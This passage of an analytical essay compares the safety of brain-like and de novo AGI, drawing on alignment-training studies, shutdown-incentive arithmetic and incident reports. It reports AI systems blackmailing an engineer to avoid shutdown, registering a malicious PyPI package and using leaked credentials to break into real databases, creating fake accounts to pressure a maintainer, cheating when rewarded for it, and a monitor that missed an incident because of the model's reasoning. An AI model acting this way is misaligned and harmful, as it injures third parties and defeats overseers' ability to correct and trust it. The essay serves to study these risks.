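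In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) taught models about a different subject, how AI systems behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AIs facing important decisions. In one version the AIs behave well, and in another they deceive people or seek power. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short dilemmas, each with a good option and a bad one. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before any further training.

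| Text about AI in the training data | Dilemmas like those in the documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contained | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a slight preference for the good option. Adding documents about good behaviour made that preference strong, even in dilemmas that no document had covered. This is an impressive result for documents that made up 1% of the text. But choosing the right answer in a two-option test doesn't show that a model would do the right thing under pressure, and these models were too weak for a more realistic test.

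All the models then received the same conventional training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AIs. The documents and the test both concerned deception and power, while the later training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, so the result doesn't show that early training generally works better than later training.

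A fairer test of timing came from models trained on the same kind of document only at the end of pretraining. After assistant training, the model trained on documents about good AIs throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time. A model that saw about a tenth as many of these documents, all in the final 1% of its base training, chose badly 15.2% of the time. On this test, late training worked almost as well as training throughout. The gap should have been much larger if early lessons were as important as Minai believes.

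Other results fit the comparison with childhood even less well. After assistant training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues think bad behaviour may be easier to correct in a model that has seen plenty of it. The good documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. The documents lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

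These pupils were also weaker than many of their teachers. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the web pages for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and systems as capable as GPT-5 Mini helped write documents for models far behind the leading models of the time. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the pupil is stronger than its teacher.

### Teaching reasons

The content of a lesson may matter more than its timing. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this. All of them came after most of pretraining, so they are forms of the civilising that Minai distrusts.

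The researchers first showed the model about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three scenarios. They then generated new answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for refusing. These reduced the rate to about 3%, even though the AI did the right thing in both sets. With more such examples, 85 million tokens in all, the rate fell to about 1%.

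In a third set of lessons, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could get something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%.

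They had similar success with reading material. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though few of the stories involved blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, with narration of its thoughts. The researchers aren't sure whether this emphasis on good mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

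The model may have treated the original test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as fictional AIs often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the stories worked by changing how the model expected an AI character to behave. An animal-like AI has no such character to play. If it blackmailed an engineer, it would do so because it wanted something, and uplifting stories might only teach it what its makers hoped to see.

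In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that what a model reads earlier can change what it learns from later training. They trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave, and only then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. As a hypothetical example, two hospital assistants might both learn to refuse to hand over patients' files, one after reading that it should protect privacy and the other after reading that it should follow hospital rules. They would behave alike until the hospital decided to sell the files. The finding is probably the best support in these experiments for teaching in a deliberate order, since the examples were the same.

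Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement was itself meant to make the model harmless. They do not claim that good early lessons would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. This is the most important gap for a brain-like AI, because reinforcement would shape nearly everything it did.

Their most encouraging results concern generalisation, or whether a lesson carries over to situations unlike those in training. Anthropic has since become more guarded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed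 to take.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that training on cases like the test could prevent misbehaviour in the test without preventing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on advice and reasons improved behaviour in a wider range of situations than training on cases did. But even this training has been tested only in a limited range of situations, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

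An animal-like AI would also keep learning after its upbringing, from whatever rewards it encountered. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, brief further training on school mathematics undid much of the effect of conventional safety training. A lifetime of experience would be a far harder test, and nobody has yet raised an AI to observe the result.

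## If it is built badly, which kind of AI does more harm?

The first AI raised from infancy will probably have faults, and so will the first AGI of any other kind. The severity of those faults therefore matters as well as their likelihood. A builder could reasonably choose the design with more faults if they usually made the AI difficult to work with, while the other design's faults led to catastrophe.

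Eth gives four reasons to expect whole brain emulations, which copy particular people, to fail less severely than de novo AI. Brains tolerate small faults. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial traits. It would start with roughly human abilities, which leaves time to intervene, and the brain's tangled structure would slow attempts to make it smarter. He thinks neuromorphic AI lacks an emulation's built-in safeguards, such as compassion, so each argument needs to be checked again before it is applied to a looser copy of the brain.

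### Small faults and missing terms

Brains tolerate damage partly because many cells share each job. Suppose 1,000 cells carry the same signal, each with its own random error. The error in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cells, so if 100 die, it grows by about 5% (√(1,000/900) ≈ 1.05). A looser copy of the brain that also spread its work across many units would be just as tolerant.

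Eth sees no reason to expect de novo AI to tolerate small faults. That is fair for hand-written code, where one wrong character can stop a program. But trained neural networks, like brains, spread their processing across many units, and engineers can often delete a large share of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Looser copies of the brain also tolerate small faults, but this doesn't set them apart from today's de novo systems.

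Safety researchers worry more about mistakes in an AI's goals than about damaged machinery. Suppose an AI divides 100 square kilometres of land between factories (*x*) and farms (*y*), and people's welfare is √(*xy*). The best division is 50 each, which gives a welfare of 50. If the builders get the balance slightly wrong, so that the AI maximises *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, it chooses 60 and 40. Welfare is then √2,400, or about 49, a loss of 2%. If they forget the farms and the AI maximises √*x*, it gives all the land to factories, and welfare falls to 0.

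The classic AI catastrophe involves a de novo maximiser with one term missing from its goal. It does harm without hostility, by treating whatever its goal leaves out, such as farms, as raw material. Minai cites the best-known version, an AI told to make paperclips, as proof that nobody can specify an objective completely enough to rule out every harmful possibility.

Defenders of biomorphic AI can reply that its faults would be more like the 60–40 division. No two people have exactly the same values, so everyone is a near miss for everyone else, yet most neighbours get along. An AI with many animal-like drives might be somewhat too proud or too curious, but its other drives would keep it tolerable.

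This is plausible for drives that engineers have copied at slightly the wrong strength, but it fails for drives they have left out. An AI without sympathy is missing a term, like the planner without farms, and it may have every other human ability, including charm. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a capable sociopath of this sort by default. A drive can also be too narrow. An AI that cared only about its creator might behave well for years, until the creator died. And neighbours with imperfect values get along partly because none of them is powerful enough to do without the others.

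### Screening for antisocial traits

Eth thinks an emulation would be much easier to screen than a de novo AI, because psychology and psychiatry already offer ways to diagnose antisocial tendencies. He also expects people to prefer uploading someone more ethical than themselves. But he concedes that this might not last. In a world like the one the economist Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, where emulations do nearly all the work, the market would select the most profitable minds.

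Screening works reasonably well for people because most candidates are harmless to begin with. Suppose 1% of them are dangerous, and an interview catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. Among those who pass, the dangerous share is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.001.

A hospital that hired 1,000 surgeons this way would probably employ about one dangerous surgeon, whose colleagues might notice. A company that screened one emulation and ran 1,000 copies of it would have a 0.1% chance of employing 1,000 dangerous workers and no harmless ones to raise the alarm.

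The odds are worse for a looser copy. The 1% figure comes from a human population, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for brain-like designs. If half of them were dangerous and the interview worked just as well, almost 10% of those that passed would still be dangerous. If the interview caught only half of the dangerous ones, the share would be about 34%.

It would probably catch fewer. Clinicians rely on a patient's history as well as on conversation, and the best-known checklist for psychopathy includes juvenile delinquency and many short marriages, which a program a few months old would not have. The program's answers might also mean something different from a person's. For example, a machine could lack fear of punishment for reasons unrelated to callousness.

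Developers do have one advantage over psychiatrists. They can replay any program, brain-like or not, from a saved moment with one detail changed.

### Time to intervene

Eth argues that the first emulation would be unlikely to take over the world, because it would have human-level intelligence and none of the seven billion people alive when he wrote had managed to do so. He thinks the first de novo AGI might be far more capable than any person from the start. Either kind could try to rewrite its own code and use the improvements to find further ones. Eth expects this takeoff to be much slower for an emulation, because the brain is messy and its design limits what anyone can do with it, so people could "pull the brakes".

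Slow growth in an AI's abilities would help a great deal. Suppose governments need six months to notice that an AI is dangerous, agree on a response and carry it out. In that time its abilities, by some suitable measure, would grow by a factor of about 1.4 if they doubled every year, but by a factor of 64 if they doubled every month.

However, an AI can become more powerful without becoming smarter. Hanson has estimated that emulations might typically think 1,000 times as fast as people, and sometimes a million times as fast. At the lower speed, a thousand copies would do a million years of thinking in a year. The copies would also start out wanting the same things, whereas would-be conquerors have always had to persuade, pay or frighten other people into helping them. Eth himself relies on the speed of emulations when he argues that they could help to solve alignment. His point about time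 to intervene therefore applies best to the earliest emulations, if they are slow and expensive to run.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to take off quickly. If the cortex is mostly one learning algorithm repeated many times, engineers could expand a copy of it by adding more units. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that no more than about 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. If his critics are right and the cortex contains a lot of specialised machinery, a copy would be slower to improve but also slower to check for safety. A defender of biomorphic AI therefore can't easily claim both that the design is simple enough to understand and that it is too complicated to improve.

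Even a tangled mind could be improved by trial and error. Its owners or the AI itself could make a small random change to each of 1,000 copies, keep the best performer and repeat, without understanding why any change worked. Eth acknowledges that each modification of an emulation would risk altering its values, but he expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into agents they don't want to be.

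Minai is more pessimistic about intervention. He expects future AGI to consist of millions or billions of small, independent agents operating in the physical world and on the internet. An early warning would be of little use if nobody could reach all of them, and Minai calls kill switches for such agents "both counterproductive and futile".

### Human vices

A faithful copy would bring a different danger, because people are not especially safe. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues admit that the human brain may seem an odd model for safe AI. People fight wars, favour their own families, parties and races, and use mental shortcuts that let others manipulate them. Copying someone admirable, such as Gandhi, might not help, because even identical twins can lead very different lives, and the copy would have experiences that Gandhi never had.

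Several people have taken over countries and killed millions of their inhabitants, though nobody has taken over the world. Each had an ordinary human brain and one body, needed sleep, and eventually died. A close copy of a person might have the same love of power without those limits. It might also be loyal to a group, as humans are, and count other AIs as its group. A de novo maximiser would feel no such loyalty, although it might still cooperate with its copies because they shared its goal.

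Mineault and colleagues propose selectively copying the reliability of human perception, the capacity to cooperate, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want. This is better than copying everything, but the good and bad features of people are hard to separate because the same abilities can serve both. Soldiers cooperate extremely well, and a torturer needs theory of mind as much as a nurse does, because both have to know what hurts.

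Minai thinks something similar is true of any capable agent. He contrasts safety attributes, such as obedience and transparency, with performance attributes, such as creativity and the ability to act without constant guidance. A robot caring for nursing home residents would need the performance attributes to be useful, but they would also let it disobey. Without them, it would keep asking for instructions or freeze when a resident did something unexpected.

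### Does an AI need an animal's drives?

Drexler would avoid giving AI animal vices by not copying animals. He points out that animals descend from creatures that each had a single point of view, performed one sequence of actions and had to survive to reproduce. No such history has shaped AI, so an AI need not have a drive to survive. He thinks the field of AI safety has largely neglected other ways of organising intelligence, some of which could be safer. To plan a flood barrier, for instance, some systems could propose designs and others could look for flaws. People would choose a design, and no system would have goals beyond its own part of the job.

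Minai disagrees, because he thinks no agent could succeed in a dangerous and changing world without self-preservation and the other basic drives. He expects more specific drives to develop from these, including risk avoidance and the urge to dominate. If he is right, a de novo AGI would have the same troublesome motives as a biomorphic one, and designers could not remove them without also losing the intelligence.

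His argument is stronger for a wild animal than for a machine with an owner. A robot in a nursing home must avoid falling down the stairs, but a simple rule against damaging itself would be enough for that. It doesn't need to mind being replaced by a newer model.

Still, an AI may resist being switched off even if nobody has given it a survival drive. Agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as power and survival, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so a penalty of more than 0.2 for touching the switch would remove the incentive to disable it. Now suppose the AI is animal-like and also values its own survival at 5. Disabling the switch gains it 0.2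 × (1 + 5) = 1.2, so the penalty has to be six times as large. The animal-like AI also still has a reason to resist after finishing the task, when the first AI no longer does.

So copying an animal can make an existing problem worse, though how much worse depends on whether de novo systems lack the drive to survive. Language models may have it, since they learn from the writing of people who want to live. Minai cites a study by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that language models' values become more coherent as the models get larger, and that in some cases AIs "value themselves over humans". Drexler's alternatives would also face commercial pressure, because a firm that waits for people to choose among plans will lose some business to one that doesn't. Trading programs already act within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade.

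### Outcomes worse than death

A machine that resembles people might torture them, which would be worse than killing them. People sometimes hurt others for pleasure or revenge, whereas a paperclip maximiser is indifferent to anyone's pain. One forum commenter illustrated the problem with invented odds, giving an alien AI a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of letting humanity thrive. The commenter gave a human-like AI that isn't properly aligned a 90% chance of letting humanity thrive, a 9% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of torturing people.

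To compare them, let a good future be worth 1, death 0 and torture −*T*. The alien AI is worth 0.01, and the human-like AI is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 − 0.01 × *T* = 0.9 − 0.01*T*.

The human-like AI is better only if 0.9 − 0.01*T* is greater than 0.01, which means *T* must be below 89. Someone who thinks a future of torture is 50 times as bad as a good future is good should choose the human-like AI, but if they think it is 100 times as bad, they should choose the alien one, even though that means almost certain death.

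The answer depends on the odds assumed for each AI, and 90% is generous for a human-like AI that nobody has managed to align. The table varies that figure and keeps the alien AI's at 1%.

| Chance that the human-like AI brings a good future | Chance of torture | It is the better choice if *T* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 89 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 890 |
| 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0 |

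The last row represents a copy with none of the human decency and a trace of the human cruelty. It is never the better choice, because it lacks the advantage of resembling people but keeps some of the risk. The comparison also assumes that the alien AI would never torture anyone, but it might if it found that threats worked or that experiments on people were informative. If its chance of doing so were 0.5%, the threshold in the first row would rise from 89 to 178.

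These sums leave out harm to the AI itself, which might also be able to suffer. The case for this is strongest for an emulation, since it would reproduce whatever brain processes give rise to pain. A looser copy might reproduce them too, especially if its builders included pain among its drives. There is no agreed way to tell whether an AI can suffer, and the harm from a mistake could be enormous if there were many fast copies. The possibility of suffering would also make the machine harder to manage, since its owners might hesitate to punish, alter or delete it. Drexler suggests that some designed systems might be incapable of suffering, which would count considerably in their favour if anyone could confirm it.

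### How today's systems fail

De novo systems have already done real-world harm on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, a model had to hack a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret data, known as a flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

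The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It found that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It set out to register the name and upload malicious code. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it looked for a phone number to get one and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all run by security firms that check new software. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

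Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. At one point it noted that PyPI's bot defences seemed "like the REAL internet" and that a real upload would be wrong. One step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from earlier points it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

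Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with changes, which psychiatrists cannot do with a patient's past. Separate copies of the model, each shown one piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about roughly 1% of them. When researchers added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

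Reminders quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before its next move, and 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the message.

Anthropic calls the two underlying faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In all four cases, it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models pursued a narrow goal at strangers' expense, somewhat like the planner that ignored farms. That is far from wanting to rule the world, and it doesn't look like sadism. Unlike the planner, Mythos 5 did give strangers some weight, or the flat statement would not have stopped it. But it mostly explained them away, as when the security firms' scanners installed its package and it treated them as scripted actors.

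A biomorphic AI with working sympathy could fail in the same way, because sympathy doesn't protect victims the agent has decided are not real. Herd observed that people who take part in atrocities do this too. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this conclusion because so many of their training tasks really are simulations. This complicates Cannell's plan to raise agents in virtual worlds, since an agent that discovered it had grown up in one might doubt that anyone it met afterwards was real.

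Mythos 5 behaved more deceitfully in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other companies.

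Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

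When the company recreated the scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In those runs the newer models always described the setting as simulated, and this time they were right, so the figures may overstate the danger.

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it now thinks that leaving out some training exercises probably made the model worse. These exercises rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and the company released it. A company choosing between two versions of a biomorphic AI would also be tempted to release the more useful one, and a drive that makes an agent back off is likely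 to look like laziness.

Another experiment suggests that an AI's behavior depends heavily on what its training rewards. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the standard Claude models it tested repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. That version had also learned from a great deal of human writing, including plenty that condemns cheating. A brain-like AGI that learned mainly from reward would lack even that influence to counteract a badly chosen reward.

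## Can one approach be advanced without advancing the other?

Eth ranks an emulation of a decent person as the safest AGI and a loose copy of the brain as the most dangerous. A government that accepts this ranking can't simply fund the first and refuse to fund the second, because both need fast computers and a great deal of neuroscience, and anyone can use an emulation project's published findings. A team that only wanted a profitable machine could build one from the general principles, years before anyone had enough detail to copy a particular person.

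The coupling problem is that advancing one approach may also advance the other. Eth reports that Bostrom thought even people who consider emulation safer than de novo AI might do better to promote de novo AI, because pushing for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead. Eth finds this reasonable as a general rule but thinks some technologies are exceptions.

### One dangerous transition or two

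Bostrom also had an objection to emulation that does not depend on coupling. He expected de novo AI to be the most powerful kind eventually, since the brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve an emulation. Humanity would then have to survive the arrival of de novo AI even if emulation came first, which would mean two dangerous transitions. There would be only one if de novo AI came first and went well, because later emulations would be weaker than the AI already in place.

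Eth replies that emulations would improve the odds in the second transition. Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose de novo AI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if ordinary people build it, and emulation has a 10% chance. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe when emulations help to build de novo AI. The chance of a good outcome is 0.6 if de novo AI comes first, and

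(1 − 0.1) × (1 − *d*)

if emulation does. If the emulations are no help, *d* is 0.4 and the result is 0.54, so Bostrom is right. If they halve the risk, the result is 0.72 and Eth is right. The two routes break even when *d* is one third, so on these figures the emulations would have to remove only a sixth of the danger to justify the extra transition.

Eth gives several reasons to think emulations could help make AI safer. People might choose to upload researchers who were unusually able and ethical. Fast emulations could give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from than ordinary people could in the same time. Another proposal is to wire AI into a person's nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. People are probably too slow for that, but an emulation might keep up, and connecting two programs is easier than connecting a program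 to living tissue. Hanson expects typical emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and Eth finds weaker evidence in Hanson's work that they would also be better at coordinating and preparing for disasters.

The same book also gives a reason for doubt, because Hanson's emulations live in a much more competitive economy than ours. Eth admits that firms in that economy might race to build de novo AI and treat safeguards as optional.

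According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought a second transition, from emulations to AI, would be less explosive because emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared. He also thought that controlling an AI is probably easier when the controllers' minds are closer to its own. He still thought the overall effect was unclear. In his view, promoting emulation made more sense for someone who doubted that people could solve the control problem unaided, and who worried less about neuromorphic AI or about a world with many competing powers. Concern about competing powers matters because a slow takeoff gives people time to respond but also gives rivals time to catch up.

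Coupling can reverse Eth's result even if he is right about the second transition. Suppose an attempt at emulation has a probability *n* of producing neuromorphic AI first, and that the chance of a good outcome is then only 0.3. With the more hopeful figure of 0.72 for emulation, the attempt is worth

0.72 × (1 − *n*) + 0.3 × *n*,

which falls below 0.6 once *n* is more than about 29%. Few people who know the field would put the risk of that kind of accident so low, given that a loose copy needs less information than an exact one.

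### Tools that favour emulation

Eth proposes speeding up the development of tools that emulation needs more than neuromorphic AI does. He suggests nanoscale neural probes, which would work in parallel in large numbers and be small enough to record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain. Nobody had built one when he wrote in 2017.

Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without such probes, because so much of the brain's processing happens on a scale smaller than a cell. Neurons compute within their branches as well as by firing. They communicate through local electric fields, about 10 common neurotransmitters, and some 200 less common chemicals, some of which drift through the space between cells. An electron microscope can show the brain's structure in enough detail, but only after the brain is dead and sliced. MRI works on living people but is far too coarse, and electrodes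 that record single cells can't follow a whole circuit. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom proposed doing without probes by combining mass scanning of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth is very doubtful that this would work, since cells in a dish often behave differently from cells in a brain.

A neuromorphic design could skip most of these details. If its builders don't understand a part of the brain, they can write a different algorithm that does the same job.

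Better probes would still help neuromorphic AI somewhat, and might bring it ahead of de novo AI. Eth argues that the net effect could be good anyway, because emulation and neuromorphic AI have so much in common that they will probably arrive close together. Suppose that without better probes, neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2060, emulation in 2063 and de novo AI in 2080. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation arrives in 2053, two years before neuromorphic AI. If de novo AI was going to arrive in 2040, it still comes first. Probes would put neuromorphic AI in the lead only with an unlucky combination of dates.

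The weak point is the assumption that emulation and neuromorphic AI will arrive close together, which Eth's own argument undermines. If emulation requires the chemistry of every synapse, while a neuromorphic design requires only the main ideas of how the brain works, the gap between them could easily be 30 years. A tool that closed ten years of that gap would mostly bring forward neuromorphic AI, the kind he fears.

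Faster computers would also advance more than one approach. They favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, since an emulator has to simulate more detail, but they also let developers of any kind of AI succeed by brute force without understanding the result. Eth advises supporting safeguards rather than trying to slow risky technologies. Few people work on probes or AI safety, so one more person makes a difference, whereas a campaign to slow neuroscience or AI would provoke a backlash and might leave the work to the least careful teams.

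### Which part of the brain to study first

If Byrnes's two-part model of the brain is right, there is another way to separate the useful knowledge from the dangerous knowledge. The cortex's learning algorithm would make a machine capable, while the small circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem would explain why people care about one another. It would then be better to map those circuits before working out the algorithm.

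The order of discovery matters because publishing the cortex's learning algorithm might show everyone how to build an AGI, while publishing a full account of compassion would not. The first companies to use the algorithm would have to invent a reward function in a hurry, and Byrnes expects a reward function chosen that way to produce a callous machine. The longer the work on drives stays ahead of the work on learning, the more time designers have to test ideas about motives on systems too weak to do much harm.

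Byrnes has worked in this order himself. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that he spent the previous year studying how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work in the brain, then turned to applying what he had learned to alignment, which he found much harder. His experience suggests that even a complete account of human drives might not show how to build them into a machine.

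Neuroscientists may not be able to map the hypothalamus before the cortex either. A microscope that can map a mouse's hypothalamus can also map its cortex, and most people who buy one want to study perception or memory. The hypothalamus is also an awkward place to begin because it relies heavily on chemical signals that spread beyond the connections between cells. A wiring diagram therefore leaves out more of what matters there than it would in the visual system. And if evolution built social machinery into the cortex itself, mapping the regions beneath it would not reveal all of that machinery.

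### Brain maps and brain-inspired AGI

Wiring maps have progressed quickly, but a map of a whole human brain is still far off. In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, and 40 years later simulations still reproduce only part of its behaviour. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with almost 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

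Both projects bear on Eth's dispute with Sandberg and Bostrom. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a simulation, using very simple, identical model neurons. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the cells that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. A circuit's wiring alone can evidently reveal a good deal about its function. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy principles, but much less so for emulation, because a model that gives every neuron the same properties leaves out whatever makes one fly differ from another. The MICrONS team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in a living mouse before slicing its brain, which is close to the combination of methods that Eth doubted. This has worked for a tiny piece of cortex, but nobody has shown that it captures enough to recreate an animal.

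Brain-inspired AGI has had a few dedicated backers. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, started the Thousand Brains Project, an open-source effort to build learning systems modelled on the repeated columns of the cortex. The Astera Institute, a Californian foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has funded Byrnes's safety research and an AGI laboratory that drew on neuroscience. Companies spend vastly more on language models.

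Small budgets are only mildly reassuring if Byrnes is right about how little is missing. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he expects that someone will eventually either reverse-engineer the cortex's algorithm or reinvent something like it. Controls on brain research could delay reverse-engineering but would not prevent reinvention, since a programmer who had never opened a neuroscience textbook might find the same algorithm while trying to make a robot learn faster. The resulting machine would be de novo in origin but would still be brain-like in every respect that worries Byrnes.

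### Is there a ceiling for language models?

How much this matters depends on whether language models reach AGI first. They are well ahead, and developers keep improving them with further reinforcement learning. Byrnes doubts they will reach AGI, and his argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is about how people change as they learn.

A language model that has read enough Georgian can write like a student in her first month of learning it, with a beginner's mistakes, or like the same student a year later. But it has copied two results of her learning, not the process that led from one to the other. To learn a language that nobody had ever written down, the model would need that process and would have no text to copy it from. Byrnes thinks a longer prompt would not solve the problem, because a system that weighs possible explanations can't settle on one it can't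 represent. A program that kept retraining the model on its own experience might work, but he says the learning would then come from that program and not from imitation.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* complained that Byrnes had not explained why imitation couldn't lead to discoveries far from anything people had done. Mathematics is a good test of whether it can, because a proof of an open problem is by definition not in the training text.

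Until the late summer of 2026, a sceptic could still explain most of the results. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted them into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The best example of the first was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be inverted using polynomials. Finding it meant searching a huge number of candidates, but checking it was quick, so a well-read imitator with a lot of computing power might have managed it.

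The autumn results are much harder to explain in this way. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of that number is wrong by less than about 2 × 10¹⁰. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1.

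Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that AI had proved this weaker statement first and that human experts had worked through the argument. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it to a wider family of functions. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof filled about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within the same ten days, AI helped to separate two major classes in algebraic complexity theory.

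So language models can go well beyond what people already know, even though they learn by imitation.

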